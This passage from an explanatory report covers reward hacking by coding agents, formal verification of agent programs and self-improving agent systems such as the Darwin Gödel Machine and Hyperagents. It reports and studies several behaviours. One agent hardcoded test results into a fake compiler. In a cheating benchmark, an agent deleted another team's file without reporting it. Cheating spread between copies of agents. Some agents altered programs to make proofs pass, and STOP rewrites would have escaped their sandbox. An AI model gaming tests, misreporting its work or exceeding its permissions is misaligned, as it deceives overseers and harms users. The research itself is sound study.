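Coding agents improved their programs over many rounds, and all the models came close to passing every visible test. Their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the search chose which version to improve. Weaker models generally had larger gaps.

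The gap also tended to grow with program length. Zhao and colleagues estimated that the 90th-percentile gap across runs rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so a short program can also have serious hidden faults.

One agent clearly engaged in reward hacking when asked to write a compiler for the C programming language. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognised each test and returned the stored result, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search discarded this version because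 it ranked programs by their visible score.

Such exploits were rare, and more often agents wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its grouping code could not find columns that a join had produced. Zhao and colleagues include these failures in their measure of reward hacking, although they say the agent did not cheat deliberately. Combined features are harder to program than single ones, so an honest programmer of limited skill would also have a gap between visible and hidden test scores. The figures are therefore better evidence of how faulty a program can be while passing its visible tests than of how often agents cheat.

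Adding tests for combined features to the visible set reduced the gap from 35 to 9 points in the database task, but widened it by 25 points in the compiler task and hardly changed it in several others. More rounds of improvement did not reliably help either. In an earlier experiment on speeding up code for graphics processors, the same group found that the gap between apparent and real success widened from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Asking the agent to review its work for reward hacking helped under some settings but made the problem worse on another set of tasks.

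People can also choose tests that miss one kind of error. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under continuous human supervision, and the compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs. In SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled nearly all valid programs correctly, but it also accepted many invalid programs that it should have rejected. The standard suite did not test for this. The firm would make the same mistake if it tested the invoice program only on months when everyone had paid.

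### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures cheating more directly. It gives agents ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

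The exact ranking is uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance, so the firm's choice of model matters a great deal. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself.

Instructions can reduce cheating without eliminating it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks in which an agent had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. However, four models cheated more when told not to. Agents also searched the web less for published solutions and probed the test's own infrastructure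 more.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive, and warns that cheating can mislead users when success is hard to verify. For example, an agent matching payments to invoices could make the totals agree by assigning leftover payments to unpaid invoices, and its report would look better than an honest one.

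### Cheating that spreads between agents

If the system splits the month among several copies, the others may imitate a shortcut that one of them takes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test had a wrong expected answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just for that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

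Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submitted code, labeled by whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

One explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. Some cheated even when the record was empty if the instructions said that code would be accepted when it passed the visible tests. With that instruction, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it. Another explanation is that agents learn a working method from the record. Vaid also found evidence for this, because some agents copied cheats that had been rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

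Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, 11% of agents cheated in the next round and 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the figure after three rounds was 12%. The timing of warnings mattered in the smaller teams, where 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted.

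These results depend on the model and the situation. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid usually planted the first cheat, and passing all the tests required cheating on every problem. None of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Still, the experiments give the firm good reason to follow Vaid's advice and label a copy's code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The firm could also remove rejected code from the shared record, but Vaid did not test whether that would stop cheating from spreading.

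### What a proof adds

Unlike a test, which covers one input at a time, a proof can cover every possible input. It needs a specification, a program, and an argument that the program meets the specification, written so that a computer can check each step. The specification usually has a precondition, which states what the program may assume, and a postcondition, which states what must be true when the program finishes. For the invoice program, the precondition could be that no two invoices share a number, and the postcondition could be that the report lists each invoice exactly once.

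Suppose the program goes through the folder and writes one line for each invoice. The proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that stays true however many times the loop has run:

1. After i invoices, the report contains exactly one line for each of the first i invoices, and no other lines.
2. This is true at the start, when i is zero and the report is empty.
3. If it is true for i invoices, the next pass adds one line for the next invoice, so it is also true for i + 1.
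4. The loop stops after the last invoice. The report then lists each invoice exactly once.

The argument works for a folder with any number of invoices. In Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs, the programmer writes the specification and the invariant next to the code, and a built-in verifier checks the argument.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, limits what any automatic checker can do. It concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

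No checker can decide for every program whether it lists each invoice exactly once. If one could, we could also use it to find out whether any program P ever finishes. We would put P in front of a correct invoice lister, so that the listing starts only when P has finished. The combined program would list the invoices if P finishes and produce nothing if P runs forever. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for all programs whether they finish.

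Despite the theorem, one can still write a particular program together with a proof, as in the four steps above. A verifier such as Dafny's accepts a program only when it can confirm the proof, so it will reject some correct programs, but it will not accept an incorrect one unless the verifier itself has a fault. This suits a system that writes its own programs, because the system can discard a program it can't prove correct and write a simpler one.

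### Guarding each call to a model

The invoice program asks a language model which payment belongs to an invoice, and no current verifier can prove that the model will choose correctly. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, avoid this problem by proving only what the program does with the model's answer. Each call has a contract, a condition that its result must satisfy. In the invoice program, a guarded call might look like this:

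```
function choose_payment(inv, options):
    # contract: the result is one of the options, or "none"
    note = ""
    repeat 5 times:
        answer = ask_model("Which payment, if any, is for this invoice?",
                           inv, options, note)
        if answer in options or answer == "none":
            return answer
        note = "This answer was not on the list: " + answer
    return "none"                             # the fallback
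```

If the model invents a payment, the program rejects the answer and sends the model the reason. After five failures, the program returns "none" and the invoice goes into the report as unmatched. The contract therefore holds whatever the model does, so the rest of the proof can rely on it without considering the model's weights.

SEVerA builds a whole program from such calls:

1. A planner, which is also a language model, proposes guarded calls for the task, including their contracts, prompts and fallbacks. The verifier checks that every fallback satisfies its contract.
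2. The planner writes a program in Dafny that combines these calls with ordinary functions supplied by the user.
3. The verifier tries to prove that the program meets the user's specification. If it can't, it returns the paths that it could not prove, and the planner tries again.
4. If the model's weights are accessible, training can then teach the model to satisfy the contracts more often and do the task better. Training can't invalidate the proof, because the proof holds for any weights. A rewrite of the program would need a new proof.

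SEVerA repeats this process, keeps the programs that pass verification, and returns the one with the best score on a set of training examples.

Banerjee and colleagues tested this on several kinds of work. In the two Dafny benchmarks, the agent received a program with its specification and had to add the annotations the verifier needed. A separate specification for the agent allowed it to add annotations but not to change the program. In the customer-service benchmark, each action had to follow company policy, for example on refunds. In the mathematics benchmark, each answer had to be a valid formula. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of tasks completed correctly, and the second is the percentage of outputs or conversations that broke the specification.

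| Task and model | Model alone | Best rival method | SEVerA without the specification | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.7 / 8.1 | 86.9 / 4.0 | 84.8 / 5.1 | 97.0 / 0 |
| DafnyBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.7 / 10.3 | 81.6 / 8.2 | 79.2 / 7.9 | 89.1 / 0 |
| Customer service for a shop, Qwen3-8B | 11.3 / 76.3 | 42.2 / 0 | 49.4 / 10.3 | 53.6 / 0 |
| Customer service for an airline, Qwen3-8B | 13.2 / 68.4 | 39.4 / 0 | 44.7 / 25.5 | 52.6 / 0 |
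| Mathematical formulas, Qwen3-8B | 38.3 / 10.6 | 44.7 / 2.1 | Not reported | 66.0 / 0 |

In the Dafny tasks, an agent can make verification easier by changing the program it has to verify, for example by giving a variable a different starting value. A proof checker alone does not prevent this form of reward hacking, which appears in the results. On HumanEvalDafny, the verifier accepted 76.8% of the outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, but only 73.7% were both verified and faithful to the original program. The remaining accepted outputs had valid proofs of altered programs. SEVerA prevented this because its specification required a separate check that compared the output with the original.

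The proofs guarantee the zeros in the last column, so the higher success rates are more surprising. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the higher rates to the search, which had to discard programs that relied on shortcuts. Most of the gain remained when they excluded the cases where the fallback supplied the answer, so the fallback can't be the main explanation. But the airline test had fewer than 40 tasks, so SEVerA's lead over its best rival there is only about five tasks.

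A fallback keeps the program within its rules but often fails to do the job. It produced the final result in 5.1% of cases on HumanEvalDafny and in 21.6% on the airline tasks, where the fallback alone would have completed only 5.4% of tasks. If the model in the invoice program always failed its contract, the report would list every unclear payment as unmatched. That report would satisfy the specification, but the accountant would have to match those payments herself.

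The guarantee also depends on parts that SEVerA does not prove correct. Users supply the ordinary functions, the descriptions of what they do, and the checkers that decide whether an answer satisfies its contract. The system then translates the verified Dafny program into Python before running it. An error in any of these could make the guarantee false. The specification also does not limit resource use, such as the number of calls to a model.

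Language models can already write a useful amount of verified code under these conditions. SEVerA's planner found a program that passed verification within ten attempts for the Dafny, customer-service and mathematics tasks. It also succeeded in 33 of 35 cases in a separate test of finding formulas that fit noisy data and stay within known bounds. The 97.0% and 89.1% in the table measure only the ability to complete a proof for an existing program. Those results came from a model released in 2025, so newer models can probably do better. But people supplied the specifications in all these tests, and most of the programs were far shorter than the largest ones in SpecBench.

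### The specification gap

A program can meet its specification and still fail to do what the firm wanted. The firm can add requirements to its specification one by one, but each version below still leaves room for a bad report:

| What the proof guarantees | A report that satisfies it and is still wrong |
|---|---|
| The report lists each invoice exactly once | It lists all 400 invoices as unpaid |
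| Also, it uses every payment in exactly one match or lists it as left over | It matches invoices and payments at random |
| Also, the amounts in every match are equal | It assigns a €1,000 payment to the wrong customer, who owes the same amount |
| Also, every matched payment carries the invoice number | It lists a paid invoice as unpaid because the customer mistyped the number |

The last version is too strict for some payments and excludes transfers that cover several invoices. Relaxing it would require a rule for how closely a misspelt reference must match. The firm could write one, but no rule can recover what a customer meant when the transfer doesn't show it, and two people who know the customer might disagree about what was meant.

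A proof that two amounts are equal is also limited to the amounts stored in the program, which may not match the real ones. If the model misread a €1,000 invoice as €100, the proof would still hold for the wrong figure. A proof would not show that the two-euro allowance for bank fees is too generous if the specification contains that allowance.

A system can draft the specification from the firm's request, but it may then put the same misunderstanding into both the specification and the program. A written specification still helps because people who can't program can check it. An accountant can understand "each invoice appears exactly once", and she may notice that it leaves out the amounts. She is less likely to notice the omission in several hundred lines of code.

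### The argument over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from small programs to powerful AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and co-authors, 2024) proposes that developers support claims of safety with a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier. The world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

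The main argument for using proofs is that tests can't cover every situation a powerful system might meet, and a capable system may behave differently if it can recognise a test. A proof covers all the situations in the world model at once. Even if an AI system produces a proof by methods that nobody understands, a much simpler program can check it, so people could use proofs from a system that they would not trust to report on its own work.

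Sceptics object that the hard part is describing the world and what counts as harm. A theorem about a program is certain only because the rules of the programming language are exact, but no comparable rules describe how customers, markets or human bodies will react to an AI system's actions. Even a modest requirement, such as never sending a reminder to a customer who has paid, depends on the bank's statement being complete. They also argue that proofs take too much work, and that nobody can prove much about the inside of a large neural network.

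The objection that verification takes too much work is much weaker as of 2026. SEVerA averaged 18 seconds per program in HumanEvalDafny and completed nearly all the proofs. It also shows that some guarantees are possible without understanding the model's weights, because ordinary code can check each of the model's answers before the program uses it. But Banerjee and colleagues consider it intractable to verify an agent program completely, including the large models inside it. Their guarantees cover only properties that can be written in a contract and tested by a checker.

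Better proof-writing helps much less with the world model and the specification. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, but people have to judge whether the specification expresses what they want. Supporters can reply that a test suite has the same weakness, as shown by the compiler that accepted invalid programs, and that a partial guarantee is better than none. Sceptics can accept this and still doubt that partial guarantees are enough to make a system safe.

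The disagreement is smaller for rules about the program's own actions. The firm can state exactly that the invoice program must never call the bank's payment function, and proving this requires no theory of how customers behave. The proof must assume that the program has no other route to the bank, which the firm can enforce by isolating the system. But to check whether the program matches payments with garbled references to the right invoices, the accountant still needs random samples that the system has not seen. She can use the rule of three to work out how little a small sample can show.

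## How a system rewrites its own code

A system that edits its own code can affect every task program it writes afterwards. Researchers were building such systems long before language models could write code. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived one of them, EURISKO, in 1976. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next, and could create and change these rules, including ones about how it organised its own work. One such rule recommended splitting a list of tasks that had grown to more than four times the average length.

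Lenat's program AM discovered mathematical concepts by making small changes to code in LISP, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. The same kinds of change almost always made a good heuristic useless, so in a later program, *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983), he divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, such as its conditions and actions. Changing one part then usually gave a rule that at least made sense. EURISKO could also edit the control code that determined what it did next, but Lenat reports that this always led to bugs.

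EURISKO's best-known success came in a tournament of Traveller, a game in which players design fleets within a budget. It simulated about 10,000 battles and arrived at the winning fleet with a good deal of help from Lenat. According to an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, he left the program running each night and checked it in the morning, sometimes removing errors and unpromising rules or adding new rules. One rule had listed itself as the creator of other useful rules, which would have led EURISKO to use it more often. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* quotes Lenat as splitting the credit 60/40 between himself and the program, partly because he had caught flawed rules that would have wasted a lot of time.

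### The common loop

Newer systems use tests for much of the pruning that Lenat did by hand. Most of them repeat the same steps, which might look like this for the invoice system:

1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks one of its stored versions to modify.
2. **Diagnose its failures.** A language model reads the records of past work and finds, for example, that the matching programs keep mishandling transfers that cover several invoices.
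3. **Propose a change.** The model suggests a new instruction: look for combined payments before matching single ones.
4. **Build the child.** The system copies the parent's code and edits the copy.
5. **Test the child.** The new version writes matching programs for old months with known answers.
6. **Keep or drop it.** An acceptance rule decides whether the child stays available for later use.

SICA, a self-improving coding agent from 2025, is a simple example. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the agent with the best benchmark result becomes the parent of the next version. One sub-agent studies the archive of earlier results and proposes an improvement, another writes the code, and the system verifies the result separately. The system keeps these edits, whereas some agents write tools for a single problem and then discard them.

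### STOP: improving the improver

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to improve the program that prompts GPT-4 for improvements. This program, which they call an improver, receives a program s, a function u that scores programs, and access to a language model L. It prompts the model for several better versions of s and returns the one with the highest score. In the invoice example, s could be the matching program and u the share of old invoices that it matches correctly.

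An improver is itself a program, so it can also work on its own code. This requires a score for improvers, and STOP uses the average score of the programs that an improver produces:

û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over a set of training tasks

Each round then applies the current improver to itself:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The original improver asked for ideas and kept the best one. GPT-4 added search strategies, such as developing several good attempts in parallel, or exploring widely at first and more cautiously later. The main test was a puzzle about finding a hidden pattern in strings of zeros and ones, some of which were mislabeled. Across five runs, the average score on new puzzles rose after one to three rounds of self-improvement.

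Zelikman and colleagues also tested one of the better improvers on five other kinds of problem, and it did better than the original on all of them. In 3-SAT, where a program has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, programs from the original improver scored 21.2% and those from the new one scored 75.1%.

When the same loop ran with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average performance fell over the rounds, and only 12% of GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3%. STOP keeps one improver at a time, so a bad rewrite becomes the starting point for the next round.

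The scoring function also had a flaw that made it report an accuracy of over 1,000% when one program returned its predictions in an unexpected arrangement. In 0.42% of 10,000 proposed rewrites, GPT-4 wrote code that would have run outside the sandbox.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI agent. Nobody can prove, for instance, that a language model will work better with an extra search tool. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with benchmark tests and borrowed an idea from evolution by keeping many versions of the agent at once.

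Their system, DGM, started with one deliberately simple coding agent. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had a shell and a basic file editor. Each of 80 rounds produced one new agent:

1. The search picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. The language model reads records of the parent's test runs and describes one feature to add.
3. The parent receives this description as an ordinary programming task and edits a copy of its own code.
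4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. A child that can do so goes on to 50 more.
5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The search discards all others.

These steps apply to SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems that Live-SWE-agent also used. A child that solved more than 40% of the 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two was tested on more tasks, for a total of 200, because results on 60 tasks were too noisy to separate the leaders.

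The chance of becoming a parent rises with an agent's score and falls with the number of working children it already has. In simplified form, the weight of agent i is

wᵢ = scoreᵢ / (1 + childrenᵢ)

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.1. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.3, so the search is three times as likely to pick it. Every agent in the archive still has some chance of being picked.

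DGM's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The gain on the full set is the better estimate, because the highest of many scores on the same tasks is partly due to luck.

The agent changed its own code so that it could view files by line and replace short pieces of text, whereas the original editor could only show or replace a whole file. It also began to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best.

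Two comparisons show which parts of the method mattered. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026), a secondary analysis, brings together the published figures:

| Version of the search | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50% | 38% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23% | 14% |

Without an archive, the search made almost no progress, because a poor change held back every later version. The full system's best line of agents included two that scored worse than their parents, at rounds 4 and 56, but the line later outperformed all earlier agents.

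The middle row of the table is more directly relevant to self-improvement. There, the starting agent made every change, so agents did not benefit from their own better code when editing. The score still rose by 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench Verified and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so well over half of the gain required only a search in which the editor never improved. The rest is evidence that better agents also made better changes, although repeating the whole search could give a different result.

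The improvements also helped with a different model and different tasks. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5, the starting agent solved 19.0% of 200 problems and the best agent solved 59.5%. The agent developed on SWE-bench Verified also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. But the search took about two weeks, and the agent it produced was still weaker than the best proprietary agents of the time.

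The simple starting agent left plenty of room for improvement. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) set a harder standard by asking coding agents to build agents that could compete with human-designed ones. The agents they built beat the human baseline's average score in only 5 of 39 combinations of model and task.

### Scoring a version by its descendants

DGM assumes that agents that do well on benchmark tasks will also produce good successors. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best result among its descendants. For the measure that DGM uses, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 0.38 on Polyglot.

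Their own system, HGM, judges an agent by its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants:

clade score = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose one version of the invoice system passes 14 of 20 tests and its children pass 16 of 60, for a clade score of 30/80, or 38%. Another version passes 10 of 20 tests, but its children pass 45 of 60, for a clade score of 69%. DGM would rank the first version higher because it passes more tests itself, while HGM would favor modifying the second because its clade score is higher.

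HGM chooses a parent by Thompson sampling. It draws a random number for each agent from the range of values that the results of the agent's clade make plausible, then picks the agent with the highest number. A clade with few tests has a wide range, so its agent still has a chance of being picked.

HGM also tests agents one task at a time, so it can quickly stop testing a child that keeps failing. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. That allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

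The clade score correlated much better with the results of later descendants, at 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues excluded the most closely related test results because the measure would otherwise have partly predicted itself. These correlations give more weight to agents with more tests. Without that weighting, HGM's advantage on SWE-bench Verified was much smaller, with a correlation of 0.51 against 0.41 for DGM.

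The final agents' scores differed less than the correlations did. From the same starting score of 40%, HGM reached 56.7% on the 60 tasks and DGM 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. HGM had a clearer advantage in processor time. For 800 tests, it used 517 hours of allocated processor time and DGM used 1,231. On Polyglot, HGM used 347 hours and DGM 2,385. HGM saved part of this time by creating and testing agents in parallel.

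Wang and colleagues also proved that a system with perfect knowledge of each clade's prospects could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources. HGM can only estimate those prospects from past tests, so the theorem supports choosing this measure but doesn't guarantee that any particular change is good.

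### Hyperagents: changing the part that makes changes

In DGM, people wrote the procedure that turns test results into an instruction for the next change, and the agent could not edit that procedure. The agent carried out the instruction itself, so better programming skills helped it modify its own code. That link is much weaker outside programming. Getting better at reading garbled payment references does not make the invoice system better at editing its own code.

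In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the procedure for modifying code editable too. A hyperagent is one program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which modifies the program, including itself. At the start, the meta agent received only the locations of the code and past test results, the number of rounds remaining, and an instruction to change any part of the code. The search kept DGM's archive and its general way of choosing parents.

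On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as DGM. The more informative tests were in paper review and robotics. For paper review, an agent read a research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. For robotics, it wrote a reward function, the scoring rule from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. Agents practised on rewards for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

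The experimenters ran each method five times and reported the median score of the best agents on held-out tasks:

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM as designed for programming | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted by hand to each kind of work | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
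| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The score in paper review rose from 0.0 to 0.710. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning how to submit an answer. Random guesses in the correct format would score about 0.5. A human-designed reviewer scored 0.630, so 0.710 is a good result but a much smaller advance than the starting score suggests.

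Hyperagents did significantly better than the versions with a fixed meta agent or no archive, but their lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant on either kind of task. The system therefore found roughly what a person would otherwise have had to build in, which saves human work even without a higher score.

Some additions to the meta agent worked like a researcher's notebook, storing the scores of earlier versions along with explanations and plans. In one note, the agent wrote that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that it planned to combine their strengths. It later noted that version 66 was too lenient, accepting 94% of papers.

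To find out whether such habits were useful elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents from paper review and robotics to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Their measure was the gain from the initial task agent to the best one produced in 50 rounds. They kept the meta agent fixed during these rounds, so it could not improve further, and transferred its two parts separately as well as together:

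| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in mathematics grading | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both parts | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The meta agent alone accounts for nearly all of the gain. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that a system can get better at making improvements and that this skill can carry over to different work. However, the format problem affects this test too, because the initial task agent again scored zero for not answering in the required form. The transferred meta agent could reliably fix that problem and build a useful grader, while the original meta agent usually could not.

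Starting with hyperagents from earlier runs made less difference in a longer search. After 200 rounds in which the meta agent could keep changing, they reached 0.640 and hyperagents starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier experience seems to have sped up early progress without detectably raising the final level, which is weak support for the idea that improvements keep compounding from one run to the next.

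The search could also improve a good existing program. When it started with a transferred meta agent and ProofAutoGrader, a grader designed by humans, it raised accuracy on the full grading benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. The average size of the grading errors hardly changed.

### ELITE: merging changes without scoring them

Testing every version on many tasks is expensive, and the winner may be suited mainly to those tasks. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, published in November, removed task scores from the loop. Their method, ELITE, relies on the fact that a model can read the code of a proposed change and judge how it would fit with others. Each generation goes through these steps:

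1. The model reads the current agent's code and suggests seven improvements, each aimed at a specific weakness.
2. It builds each improvement separately, starting from the same parent.
3. Fixed checks remove children that do not run, lack a required part or change files they should not touch.
4. The model compares the remaining children and looks for changes that work together, overlap, conflict, are unfinished or are needlessly complicated.
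5. It writes a compatible set of changes into a fresh copy of the parent.
6. Stricter checks run the new agent's tool calls and main program flow. If it fails, the parent stays in use.

In one case, one child could read a command's complete output and another reported whether the command had succeeded. ELITE combined the two features. DGM could have kept both children in its archive, but it would have needed another change to combine their features.

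The comparison used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model in every system. DGM and HGM used results on these same 60 tasks to guide their searches. Afterwards, the final agents also attempted tasks from two benchmarks that none of the searches had used. The scores are averages over three complete runs:

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task attempts during the search | Hours |
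|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | None | None |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 |

On SWE-bench Pro, ELITE was less than two tasks behind HGM, although it had received no results from those tasks. ELITE did best on the other two benchmarks, where DGM and HGM scored about the same as the starting agent. The large gains DGM and HGM made on SWE-bench Pro therefore seem mostly specific to the tasks they had used for self-improvement. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE was further behind on SWE-bench Pro, at 45.6% against 50.0% for DGM, but again led on the other two.

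DGM's original agents had transferred much better in 2025, possibly because they started from scores of 14% to 20%. At that level, a proper file editor helps with almost any task. A starting agent that already solves more than 60% of tasks has fewer such general flaws to fix.

ELITE made some of its largest gains early. In one run, the first accepted change raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more accepted changes brought it to 86.7%, though it fell twice along the way. A better starting agent, mini-swe-agent with Claude Opus 5.5, also improved, from 71.7% to 83.3%.

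Without the fixed checks, the average score fell to 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, 51.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 45.3% on Polyglot, all below the starting agent's scores. ELITE keeps only one current version, so a damaged agent that is accepted becomes the parent of the next generation. DGM's archive would still hold older versions in that case.

These results can be reconciled with Chen's finding that skills got worse when models rewrote them without feedback. ELITE's models were working on software they knew well, not on expert documents, and the checks rejected code that did not run. For the invoice system, similar checks could confirm that a new version still opens the bank statement and produces a report. They would not detect that it had started to accept payments €50 short, because it would still run.

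Ren and colleagues tested this trade-off by having the system choose whichever of seven children scored best on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, instead of merging them. This raised the score on the full set of 60 to 91.7%, higher than ELITE's, but lowered the Polyglot score to 62.0%. Only one run used this variant, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. It still suggests that task scores are more valuable when the firm's future work will closely resemble the tests.

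### What the systems could not change

All these systems leave something outside the reach of their own edits:

| System | What it can rewrite | Model weights | Tasks | How versions are selected | How versions are evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Heuristics, concepts and, with poor results, control code | None | Lenat chooses the main subjects | Its own ratings, with pruning by Lenat | Results such as simulated battles, and Lenat's judgment |
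| STOP | The improver, including its search strategy | Fixed | Fixed | The current improver picks its successor | Fixed scoring function |
| DGM | The agent's tools, prompts and working methods | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed rule based on scores and number of children | Fixed benchmark |
| HGM | As in DGM | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed rule based on clade scores | Fixed benchmark |
| Hyperagents | Also the part that proposes and makes changes | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed rule in the main experiments | Fixed tests for each kind of work |
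| ELITE | The agent's tools, prompts and working methods | Fixed | None during the search | Fixed procedure, in which the model chooses what to merge | Fixed checks that the code works |

Under the 2012 definition, hyperagents come closest to level three, because they can change the procedure by which they change themselves. But they can't decide what counts as success. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the fixed tasks, selection and evaluation limit the self-improvement that the Hyperagents experiments demonstrate. Zhang and colleagues likewise say they have not shown unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. They did let hyperagents edit the rule for choosing parents, but those results are preliminary.

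Keeping these parts fixed also makes the results easier to interpret. If an agent could rewrite its own test, a higher score might mean only that the test had become easier. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* also recommends a comparison in which the search continues but the improver is frozen. This separates the gains from better methods of improvement from the gains from searching longer.

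### Changing the weights, and AI that helps build AI

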